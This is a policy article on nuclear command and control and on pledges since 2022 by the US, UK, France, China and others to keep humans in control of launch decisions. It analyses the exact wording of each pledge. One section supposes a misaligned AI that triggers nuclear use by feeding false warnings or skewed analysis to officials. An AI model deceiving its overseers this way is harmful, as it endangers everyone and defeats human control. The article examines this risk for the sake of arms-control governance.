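# International commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

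## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where a human can stand in it

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states; India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside the treaty. In each of the nine, at most a small group may order the use of the weapons, supported by a far larger system of people, sensors, networks and procedures, usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Several militaries are exploring artificial intelligence for parts of this system. Since 2022 all five treaty-recognised states, and later India and Pakistan, have stated in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Most of these statements are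 political commitments, meaning public promises with no legal force and no agreed way to check compliance.

Requiring a human to give the launch order does not by itself put an arsenal out of an AI's reach, because the order comes late in a sequence and the person who gives it depends on everything that came earlier. The United States is the example here because it has published more about that sequence than any other nuclear-armed state.

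### From the first sensor to the crews

In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) borrows the political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between cases where the military wakes up the President because it thinks an attack is under way and cases where the President wakes up the military. The American system developed around the first case, in which minutes matter.

The process starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations send the data to three places at once: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. This stage is already semi-automated, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, but human operators still interpret the data.

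Those operators supply the first human judgement in the chain. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that missiles are on the way. If confidence is high, if other intelligence supports it, and above all if the country is already in a crisis, someone will probably notify the President, possibly within minutes of the launch. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars with a range of 3,000 miles can pick up the missiles in mid-flight. The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so a fault that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. However, the President does not have to wait for radar confirmation and might decide without it under pressure.

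Meanwhile, people join a conference call in order of seniority, ending with the President if necessary, as Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip the intermediate stages. The head of Strategic Command would likely brief the President on the options. Other advisers may be on the line or unreachable, and the President is free to ignore all of them. Once participants begin discussing actual strikes, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference under the officer who runs the Pentagon command center.

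Planners at Strategic Command write the strike options long before a crisis, following guidance that the President has issued. Lawyers review the options, which then go into the "Black Book" that a military aide carries near the President in the briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that an earlier version of the book was too dense to use quickly, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified one to a diner's breakfast menu. The President can choose one of these options, do nothing until the warheads land, or ask for a new option. Planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly fast, but a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds.

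To give the order, the President reads out a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code only proves the President's identity. The Pentagon command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Converting and sending the order takes about a minute. Launch crews check the message against codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can fire two minutes after the crews receive it. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*.

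Many people take part at this end of the chain, but none of them can easily stop the launch alone. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and only two crews need to turn their keys to fire them. The missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused. Nobody can recall or disarm them afterwards.

### How much time there is

A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast takes perhaps half that, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. A President who wants to respond before the warheads land has to complete every step in that time.

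In the land-based case, waiting for radar takes up the first ten minutes. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision. That leaves roughly thirteen minutes for the conference, the briefing and the choice, if there are no delays. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the President less than ten. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time officials need to rule out a false alarm and ends up with two or three minutes at best. The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much time they allow for assessing the warning, which is also the step where faster software looks most attractive.

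The hurry comes from a posture called launch on warning, which allows a state to fire its missiles when it detects an attack, before any warhead has landed. (Lewis uses the official American term, launch under attack.) The posture exists because silos are fixed, so an enemy knows where they are and can destroy the missiles inside unless they are launched first. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, also among the National Security Archive's documents, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The posture entered the official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

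Experts have long disagreed about whether the United States still needs the ability to fire promptly. Critics point out that the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a President who had acted on one of them within the half hour would have started a nuclear war. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, favor keeping this ability. They accept that short deadlines raise the risk of miscalculation, but they think that being able to fire promptly complicates an enemy's planning and so makes an attack less likely. They would relieve the pressure in other ways, such as giving the President better tools for presenting information.

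Other defenders say the danger is smaller than it looks. They argue that the President can wait, because many US weapons are on submarines that would probably survive an attack, and that no President is likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This is a fair reply when the signal is ambiguous, but a weaker one when a false warning looks clear. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that one can have very high confidence in a warning but almost never certainty.

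### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the President has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. This arrangement is called sole authority. The National Security Council put it in writing in 1948, and later administrations have reaffirmed it. The President need not consult anyone, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to refusal.

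Other states make launch decisions differently. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states, with much less evidence for some than for others.

| State | Who may order nuclear use | Part played by others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No one's consent necessary |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation; unclear whether either can block it |
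| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One civilian and one military official authenticate the order |
| France | President | Head of the President's military office reportedly adds a code; a separate security chain verifies the order |
| China | Central Military Commission, in practice probably its chairman | Top party leadership perhaps consulted if time allows |
| India | Prime minister, as chair of a political council | National security adviser possibly authenticates the order |
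| Pakistan | A command authority of civilians and officers under the prime minister | Consensus preferred, majority sufficient |
| Israel | Prime minister | At least one other authority, probably the defence minister |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | Senior officers possibly involved |

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry one out. Different people hold each, and most states also require two people to act together at each link in the chain that carries out the order. A second person near the top, as in Israel or perhaps Russia, might object to a leader's mistaken order, but this safeguard is weaker if both have read the same mistaken report.

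A human can also make the decision long before the event. Every British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, for use if the government has ceased to exist. Past choices included retaliating, holding fire, and leaving it to the commander's judgement. In such a case a human has decided, but without knowing anything about the war. Russia has a last-resort system, Perimetr, for sending a launch order when the leadership has gone silent.

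### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation describe the human's position in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone's approval and nobody can intervene.

People usually take their definition from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive on weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. The directive doesn't use the phrase "in the loop", but its categories match fairly well. A "semi-autonomous" weapon is intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected, which corresponds to a human in the loop. A "human-supervised autonomous" weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but operators can step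 in and end the engagement, which corresponds to a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon without such supervision leaves the human out of the loop. The department replaced the directive with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon no longer has the word "human" before "operator". This makes little difference, since an operator is still by definition a person.

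The discussion above concerns weapons that choose targets. Warning satellites and programs that summarise intelligence for a president do not choose targets, so the nuclear use of "in the loop" is an analogy. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on how far the analogy applies. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) observe that each country has its own understanding of "human control". One country might take it to mean a human in the loop, and another a human on the loop.

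Even the semi-autonomous category leaves a great deal to the machine. Under the 2012 directive, such a weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones by priority and time the shot, provided that a person decides which targets to engage. Suppose that, in a launch decision, software merges the satellite and radar data, labels forty tracks as incoming warheads with 97 per cent confidence and moves one retaliatory option to the top of the list. The officers on duty have no time to redo the analysis from the raw data, so they pass it on. The President reads it, picks the top option and reads out the code.

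A human authorised that launch, so there was a human in the loop when the order was given, but no human judged whether the forty tracks were real. In today's American system, the warning teams make that judgement. Well-intentioned changes could gradually remove them from it without changing the President's sole authority to order a launch.

### The direct path and the indirect path

An AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons in two ways. On the direct path, the AI itself issues or carries out the launch order. On the indirect path, a human gives the order because of something an AI reported, advised or did.

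The codes, safes and paired keys do a lot to obstruct the direct path, at least where humans still hold them. They establish that an order is genuine, but not that the President had a good reason for it, so an order based on a false warning will pass every one of these checks. Knight-Boyle makes much the same distinction between accidental or unauthorised launches, against which the American safeguards are strong, and launches caused by miscalculation, where everything depends on the people involved.

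A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, might cause a nuclear war even if it could never build a bomb, by convincing the people in charge of existing weapons of something false at the wrong moment. Building nuclear weapons takes rare materials, specialised plants and a lot of people, but the United States alone already has nearly four thousand, some of which can be launched two minutes after the crews receive the order. To mislead the people in charge, the AI would need a place in the flow of information and the trust of those who read its output, and militaries may give it both. An AI without bad aims could produce the same false report by mistake.

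A false warning of an attack would not easily lead to a launch. Infrared and radar data would both have to indicate an attack, officers who know the political situation would have to find the warning credible when they confer, and the President would have to decide to launch rather than wait. If an AI handled the data from only one kind of sensor, data from the other would probably reveal the false warning. This check is much weaker if a single system merges both sources before any human sees them, or if two systems share the same flaw.

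False alarms are only one version of the indirect path. In Feaver's other case, where the President wakes up the military, there may be no missiles in the air and no half-hour limit. Kehler's account of what would follow is fairly reassuring. He says the command center would want to know what was going on and why the President was asking about nuclear weapons, and would bring in other advisers. Those questions would expose a whim, but they would be less likely to expose a mistaken picture of the enemy that had built up over weeks of conventional war, from analysis that the President and the advisers had all been reading.

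## The American, British and French commitments of 2022

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Commission wanted the statement to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy, and wanted the United States to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to say the same.

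The Commission thought the United States already did what it was asking, and quoted a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which nuclear use needed the President's explicit authorisation. It conceded that nobody could verify such promises, but argued for them using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts out of fear of the other although both would do better by holding back. A government has less reason to automate its command systems if it trusts its rivals not to automate theirs, though a promise that nobody can check adds only a little trust. The Commission also admitted that some leaders might hand launch authority to machines because they trust machines more than officers to carry out orders, and that a political agreement would probably not change these leaders' minds.

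In a footnote, the Commission added that AI should help with early warning, launch detection and merging data from several sensors to weed out false detections. Its pledge would have left the authorisation of nuclear use to humans, but AI could still have influenced their decisions by helping to produce the warnings on which they acted.

### Three texts in five months

Britain was the first of the three countries to make a commitment, in June 2022. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons "at all times", and "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The ministry worried that AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but also thought that better modelling and better-informed decisions could make miscalculation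 less likely.

Six weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July that they submitted to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York (UN document WP.70). In paragraph 5, item vii, they commit to "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They describe this as "consistent with long-standing policy". The paper does not mention AI, so the commitment covers older forms of automation as well as machine learning.

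In October the U.S. Department of Defense did roughly what the Commission had asked, in broader words. Its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that "in all cases" the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The sentence ends a paragraph about preventing "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch", in which the department also maintains that its sensors are redundant, that the President would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios, and that the country does not rely on launching under attack. The word "misinformed" suggests that the department also had in mind a launch that a President orders because of a false report.

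### Reading the joint text

WP.70 contains no definitions, and how much it rules out depends on how one reads four phrases.

In the phrase **"human control and involvement"**, involvement means taking any part at all, such as watching a display or forwarding a report. Control should mean at least that the person can change or stop what happens. But the phrase fits a human on the loop as well as one in the loop, and it doesn't specify which human or what that person has to know. In the earlier example of the forty tracks, the officers who passed on the software's assessment were involved, but it is doubtful that they were in control, because they had no time to look at the raw data and no independent grounds for rejecting the result. A government that took the word "control" seriously would have to give officers that time and those grounds, but a less careful one could claim to meet the commitment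 just by having officers present.

In the phrase "all actions critical to", "all" makes the promise broad and "critical" narrows it. An action might count as critical if the decision could have been different without it. By that test, classifying a flash of infrared light as a missile would be critical, and so would putting one strike option at the top of the list. A stricter test would count only the formal steps, such as a commander's statement of confidence in the warning or the sending of the launch message, and software could do everything that feeds into them. The word "actions" slightly supports the stricter test because it suggests separate steps that somebody takes, and a program that filters data continuously in the background doesn't obviously take any.

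Each government decides for itself what is critical. WP.70 names no body that could settle the matter, and the Arms Control Association reports that there are still no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations. In practice, the judgement probably falls to the officials who specify and buy the systems, years before any crisis and largely in secret. They must make it without knowing which information will matter. A program that summarises intercepted messages may look like office software, but a president could conclude from its summaries that the enemy is about to strike.

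In the phrase "informing and executing", "executing" covers the steps after the decision: proving the leader's identity, encoding and sending the order, and turning the keys. Human control over those steps closes the direct path on almost any reading. "Informing" covers the steps before the decision, from the sensors to the briefing and the list of options. Only this word in the clause covers the indirect path, and neither the Commission's recommendation nor the British promise has an equivalent.

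However, the clause requires only that humans be involved in informing the leader, so AI could still do most of that work. Read strictly, it requires someone to judge each critical piece of information before it reaches the leader, with enough independent evidence to reject it, but a looser reading requires only that someone has read the information. American officials seem to have left room for quite a lot of AI. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Bell (2024), speaking as the State Department official responsible for nuclear affairs, called the commitment a "clear red line" on AI and automation, but also gave "providing high-quality information to decision makers" as an example of how AI could enhance stability. These statements are consistent only if the line falls somewhere between AI that helps people assess a threat and AI that assesses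 it for them, and Bell did not say where.

The clause covers the steps before and after the decision but does not state that a human makes it. This probably matters little, since a machine's decision could not be carried out without the humans who control its execution, and the American posture review names the President as the one who decides. A more practical limit is that "employment" means use, so decisions to raise alert levels or move missile launchers out of their bases seem to fall outside the promise, although they can make nuclear war more likely.

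Another item in the same paragraph of WP.70, item v, commits the three governments to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. This makes the word "control" somewhat more meaningful, because officers and leaders would need time to question a machine's report. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, read the two items together as suggesting some self-restraint in bringing AI into NC3, and backup measures against accidental use. That inference is reasonable, but neither item mentions restraint or backups.

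The three governments describe the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", presenting it as something they were already doing. If so, nothing in service in 2022 broke it, including the semi-automated processing of satellite data. This is plausible for the part of the promise about executing decisions. But it is hard to say which policy they mean for the part about informing decisions, because the rule that the Commission quoted from the 2020 handbook concerns only authorisation. The phrase may still be politically useful, since a later government that wanted to drop the promise would have to explain why it was abandoning an established policy.

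### The narrower British promise

The phrase "human political control" in Britain's June strategy does not cover "informing" a launch decision, as the American commitment does. A prime minister who ordered a launch because of a false warning generated by AI would still have kept political control, and the strategy's reference to AI in "strategic systems" shows that the ministry expected it might be used there. If the strategy were Britain's only commitment, AI could still influence a launch decision through the information given to the prime minister.

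In other respects the British text is stricter. "Political" implies that the people in control answer to the government, whereas "human" alone could mean any officer on duty. "At all times" and "our nuclear weapons" also appear to cover storage and movement in peacetime, which the joint text does not cover because it focuses on use. Britain is committed to both, so the broader promise applies wherever they differ. The ministry did not explain how either text fits with the letters that prime ministers write to submarine commanders, under which political control may consist of instructions from a prime minister who has since died.

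### Legal weight, and why the three acted together

States submit working papers to present their views to a conference, and the other parties do not have to agree to them. For example, the NPT Preparatory Committee issued a chair's summary from a 2024 meeting as a working paper, *Résumé de la présidence* (2024), and the chair pointed out that it was not an agreed text and did not reflect a consensus. WP.70 is therefore only a political commitment by the three governments that submitted it.

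The three countries offered their list as a set of measures that the review conference "could endorse", which would have given it the approval of the treaty's parties. The 2022 conference ended without an agreed document after Russia objected to passages about its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The next conference also failed, in May 2026, when the parties could not agree on how to address Iran's nuclear program and the American and Israeli war on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

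The opening of WP.70 partly explains why only three states signed it. In January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon states had declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. France, the United Kingdom and the United States presented their paper as building on the January statement, and in the same paragraph condemned the invasion and Russia's "reckless nuclear actions". Russia could hardly have signed a paper containing that condemnation. Two years later Bell still contrasted the three with "the other Nuclear Weapons States".

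The paper was thus meant both to reduce nuclear risk and to show that the three countries were more responsible than their rivals. These aims were in tension, because reducing risk works best if rivals make the same promise. In 2023 the United States proposed that all five commit themselves to a human in the loop, but Bell reported in July 2024 that they had not reached consensus. A few months later China joined the United States in a shorter statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

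### The clause that disappeared in 2023

The United States also tried to turn the promise into a general rule. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on military AI, the State Department published a political declaration for other countries to endorse. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, lists the declaration's twelve guidelines. The second repeats the operative words of WP.70 but applies them to "States" in general. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes this as the declaration's one significant innovation. Unlike WP.70, the declaration is a document about AI.

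The November version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* dropped the clause, and none of its ten measures mentions nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues attribute the removal to American consultations with allies, which suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". They do not name the allies. Britain and France had already accepted the same wording for themselves, so the doubts may have come from other countries or may have been about applying the rule to every state. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but endorsing it did not commit them to anything on nuclear weapons.

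Some of the remaining measures are still relevant to the indirect path. Measure G calls for training so that users understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Other measures call for senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include software that advises leaders or merges surveillance data. Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon. On that reading, the measures would cover software that prepared nuclear warnings for an endorsing state. They are more specific than "control and involvement" about what a human has to be able to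 do, but they are not legally binding either.

### The national reports of 2026

The nuclear-weapon states report to the treaty's other members on how they have implemented it, using a format they adopted in 2013, according to the UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*. The Arms Control Association says that France's report for the 2026 conference refers back to the 2022 commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". France thus confirmed the commitment, but the association mentions no new detail about what the commitment requires.

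The United States reworded its commitment in its May 2026 report, again promising a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" about starting or ending nuclear use. The change from "initiate and terminate" to "initiate or terminate" is minor, and if anything makes it clearer that the promise covers each decision separately. A White House rule on AI in government, which DiNapoli (2026) quotes in *The End of the Loop*, also uses "or".

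The more important difference is that the new text omits the words "all actions critical to", although the White House rule still has "actions critical to". The omission could make the promise broader than in 2022, because nobody can exempt software by calling it uncritical. It could also make the promise weaker, because the 2022 text requires a human for every critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new one. That person could be the officer who briefs the President on an assessment produced entirely by software.

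The drafters may only have been shortening the 2022 sentence. In October 2025 an American representative at the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, repeated the full 2022 wording and stood by the joint commitment with Britain and France, according to *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The same administration wrote the 2026 report, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation. Still, an official who wanted to automate more of the warning process could reconcile that more easily with the 2026 sentence than with the 2022 one.

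## The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

In May 2024 the State Department publicly asked Russia and China to match the promise that Britain, France and the United States had made in 2022. Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the department, told an online briefing that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control over nuclear weapons and "would welcome a similar statement" from China and Russia. The Japan Times described the commitment as a promise that only humans, and never AI, would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons. If Dean put it that way, the American request was already narrower than the 2022 text, which also covers the information behind a decision.

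The same month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the first round of a government dialogue on AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists the subjects as the risks of AI technologies, global governance and other issues of mutual concern, without mentioning nuclear weapons.

Little in the following months suggested that China was about to agree. Bell reported that the five nuclear-weapon states still had no consensus in July. In September, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding text under which humans should make the key decisions on nuclear use, but China did not sign it. The text covered military AI in general, so China may have objected to another part.

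Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific economic summit. Donald Trump had just won the American election, and Biden had about two months left in office. Afterwards a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides now had this agreement, which they had not had at their previous summit in Woodside, California, in 2023 (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

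### One sentence in two readouts

Each government published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting. In the American readout, the White House (2024) reported that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, although it does not mention AI. The next sentence is about the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

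The Chinese readout, which Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua, contains the phrase 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The natural translation is that the two sides should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the grammar also allows the reading that they should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. China's official English version confirms the first reading. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints it beside the American text, and the two are identical from "the need to maintain" onwards. The only difference is that the presidents "stressed" this need in the Chinese version and "affirmed" it in the American one.

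The surrounding text differs more. The main Chinese readout leaves out the American passage about addressing the risks of AI systems and the whole sentence on military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account given by a spokesperson the next day, includes both in nearly the American wording. It also changes the verb in the nuclear sentence to "affirmed." The two governments therefore published the same promise on nuclear weapons, and they apparently agreed on the military AI sentence too.

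### What "the decision" leaves out

The joint Western text of 2022 covers the actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The launch in the earlier example of the forty tracks would at least arguably break the Western promise, because no human judged the information. It would hardly break the Lima promise, because a human leader weighed the options and chose.

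Neither government has said that it reads "control" as covering the quality of the information a leader receives, and the Western governments evidently thought that information needed to be mentioned separately. It could fairly be argued that control ought to cover it, because a leader acting on a false report doesn't really control the decision.

The omission of "executing" matters less. The Lima sentence would still rule out an AI forging a launch order, or sending one that nobody had given, because no human would have controlled the decision. But it doesn't require people at the later steps, where their codes and keys would help to stop a forged order.

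The Biden–Xi statement is clearer than the longer 2022 paper in one respect, because it explicitly puts the decision itself under human control. But its wording is weaker. Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to maintaining human control, whereas Biden and Xi affirmed a need for it, accepting the principle but saying less about what their governments would do.

### A cheap first step, or China's first step

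Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". To reduce nuclear risk together, he said, "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", and human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a straightforward proposition to start with.

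China gave less explanation. The foreign ministry's overview lists the sentence among the "common understandings" reached in Lima without saying why China accepted it or what would follow. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* reports that the ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The broadest Chinese reading comes from Tsinghua CISS, which is outside the government. It describes the consensus as ensuring that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", and calls this a clear red line on the militarisation of AI. That goes well beyond what Xi and Biden agreed, which was human control over the decision to use the weapons, and is closer to Britain's promise.

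The statement can easily be criticized as requiring little of either country, and much of that criticism follows from Sullivan's own answer. If neither side was going to let a machine decide, neither gave anything up. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement. Biden was also about to leave office. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

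NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes, however, that China had not made such a statement before. The statement also came from Xi personally, whereas the Western text was a working paper for a conference. China is usually reluctant to discuss its nuclear weapons with Washington, and it has consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing arsenals, on the grounds that its own is much smaller. It may have accepted human control over launch decisions partly because that principle does not concern the size of its arsenal. Sullivan himself distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it puts them, from risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation.

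Both views can be right. The statement probably changed nothing about how either country would have handled a nuclear crisis in 2024, but it gave each government something to quote if the other later seemed to be automating its launch decisions. That is roughly what the American advisory commission had hoped for in 2021. The statement's value depends on whether anyone builds on it, and Sullivan was careful not to predict that China would.

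### Trump and Xi, 2025 and 2026

The two governments did little to build on the statement over the next year and a half. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CNAS urged him to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons during the trip and to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

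At the Beijing meeting, the two leaders made a more general agreement, to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they named the dialogue and added a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost as closely as the Lima readouts did. The Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI", and the Americans expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, where the Chinese expected it "in" November.

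Neither announcement of the dialogue and the channel mentions nuclear weapons or defines an incident. Still, the channel could be more useful against the indirect path than the Lima sentence is. If one country's AI system malfunctioned and interfered with the other's military networks during a crisis, a quick explanation, if believed, might keep the other country from treating the interference as the start of an attack.

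Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and this time they discussed human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

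The commitment Bessent described is both wider and weaker than the Lima sentence. It is wider because it covers all major military actions, including nuclear use, the conventional strikes that might lead up to it, and perhaps moves such as raising alert levels, which the nuclear promises do not seem to cover. It is weaker because a human only has to be involved, and an officer who watches a screen is involved. Bessent's phrasing even presupposes that the AI makes the decisions and a human joins in. The grammar of a spoken remark is weak evidence, but for now the remark is the most detailed public account of what the two leaders agreed.

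The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the Xinhua readout in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two had agreed, and mentions neither military decisions nor nuclear weapons. Trump said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The readout and the interview from Shenzhen overlap only loosely, whereas the two official sentences from Lima were the same.

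Nuclear weapons came up separately the same day, when Vladimir Putin joined the other two for a summit. The three leaders repeated the January 2022 statement against nuclear war and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Those lines of their declaration do not mention AI. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

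Trump and Xi seem to have neither repeated the Lima sentence in public nor withdrawn it. The Trump administration has restated America's own promise in both years, so it is unlikely to object to the principle. The likelier explanation for their silence is that AI and nuclear weapons have ended up on separate diplomatic tracks, and neither covers AI in nuclear command. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

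### What experts on both sides propose

Some of the work of linking the two subjects has taken place outside government. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial, or "Track II", dialogue on AI and national security between American and Chinese experts. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments recognise that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. The experts can also test ideas before their governments have settled on a position.

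Brookings recommends that each side use the official talks to explain how it sees a specific risk, how it tests for it and what it does to reduce it, which is a more modest aim than negotiating. The talks would continue indefinitely, perhaps with a commitment to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. They might produce mutual understandings without any formal commitment, and Brookings cites the Lima statement as an example of such an understanding.

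This format could begin to supply what the Lima sentence lacks if it were applied to nuclear warning. American and Chinese officers might compare how they test software that merges sensor data, or what an analyst must check before passing on its result, without first agreeing on a definition of "informing". CNAS's proposal for working-level talks takes a similar approach. But a description of how a warning system fails also shows how to fool it, so each side would have good reason to withhold the details the other most needs. Officials could probably still discuss general practice, such as whether a person sees the satellite and radar data separately before software combines them.

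## What United States law says

The American promises described so far come from the executive branch, so a later administration could withdraw them without asking Congress. A statute is harder to undo, but some statutes impose no legal obligations.

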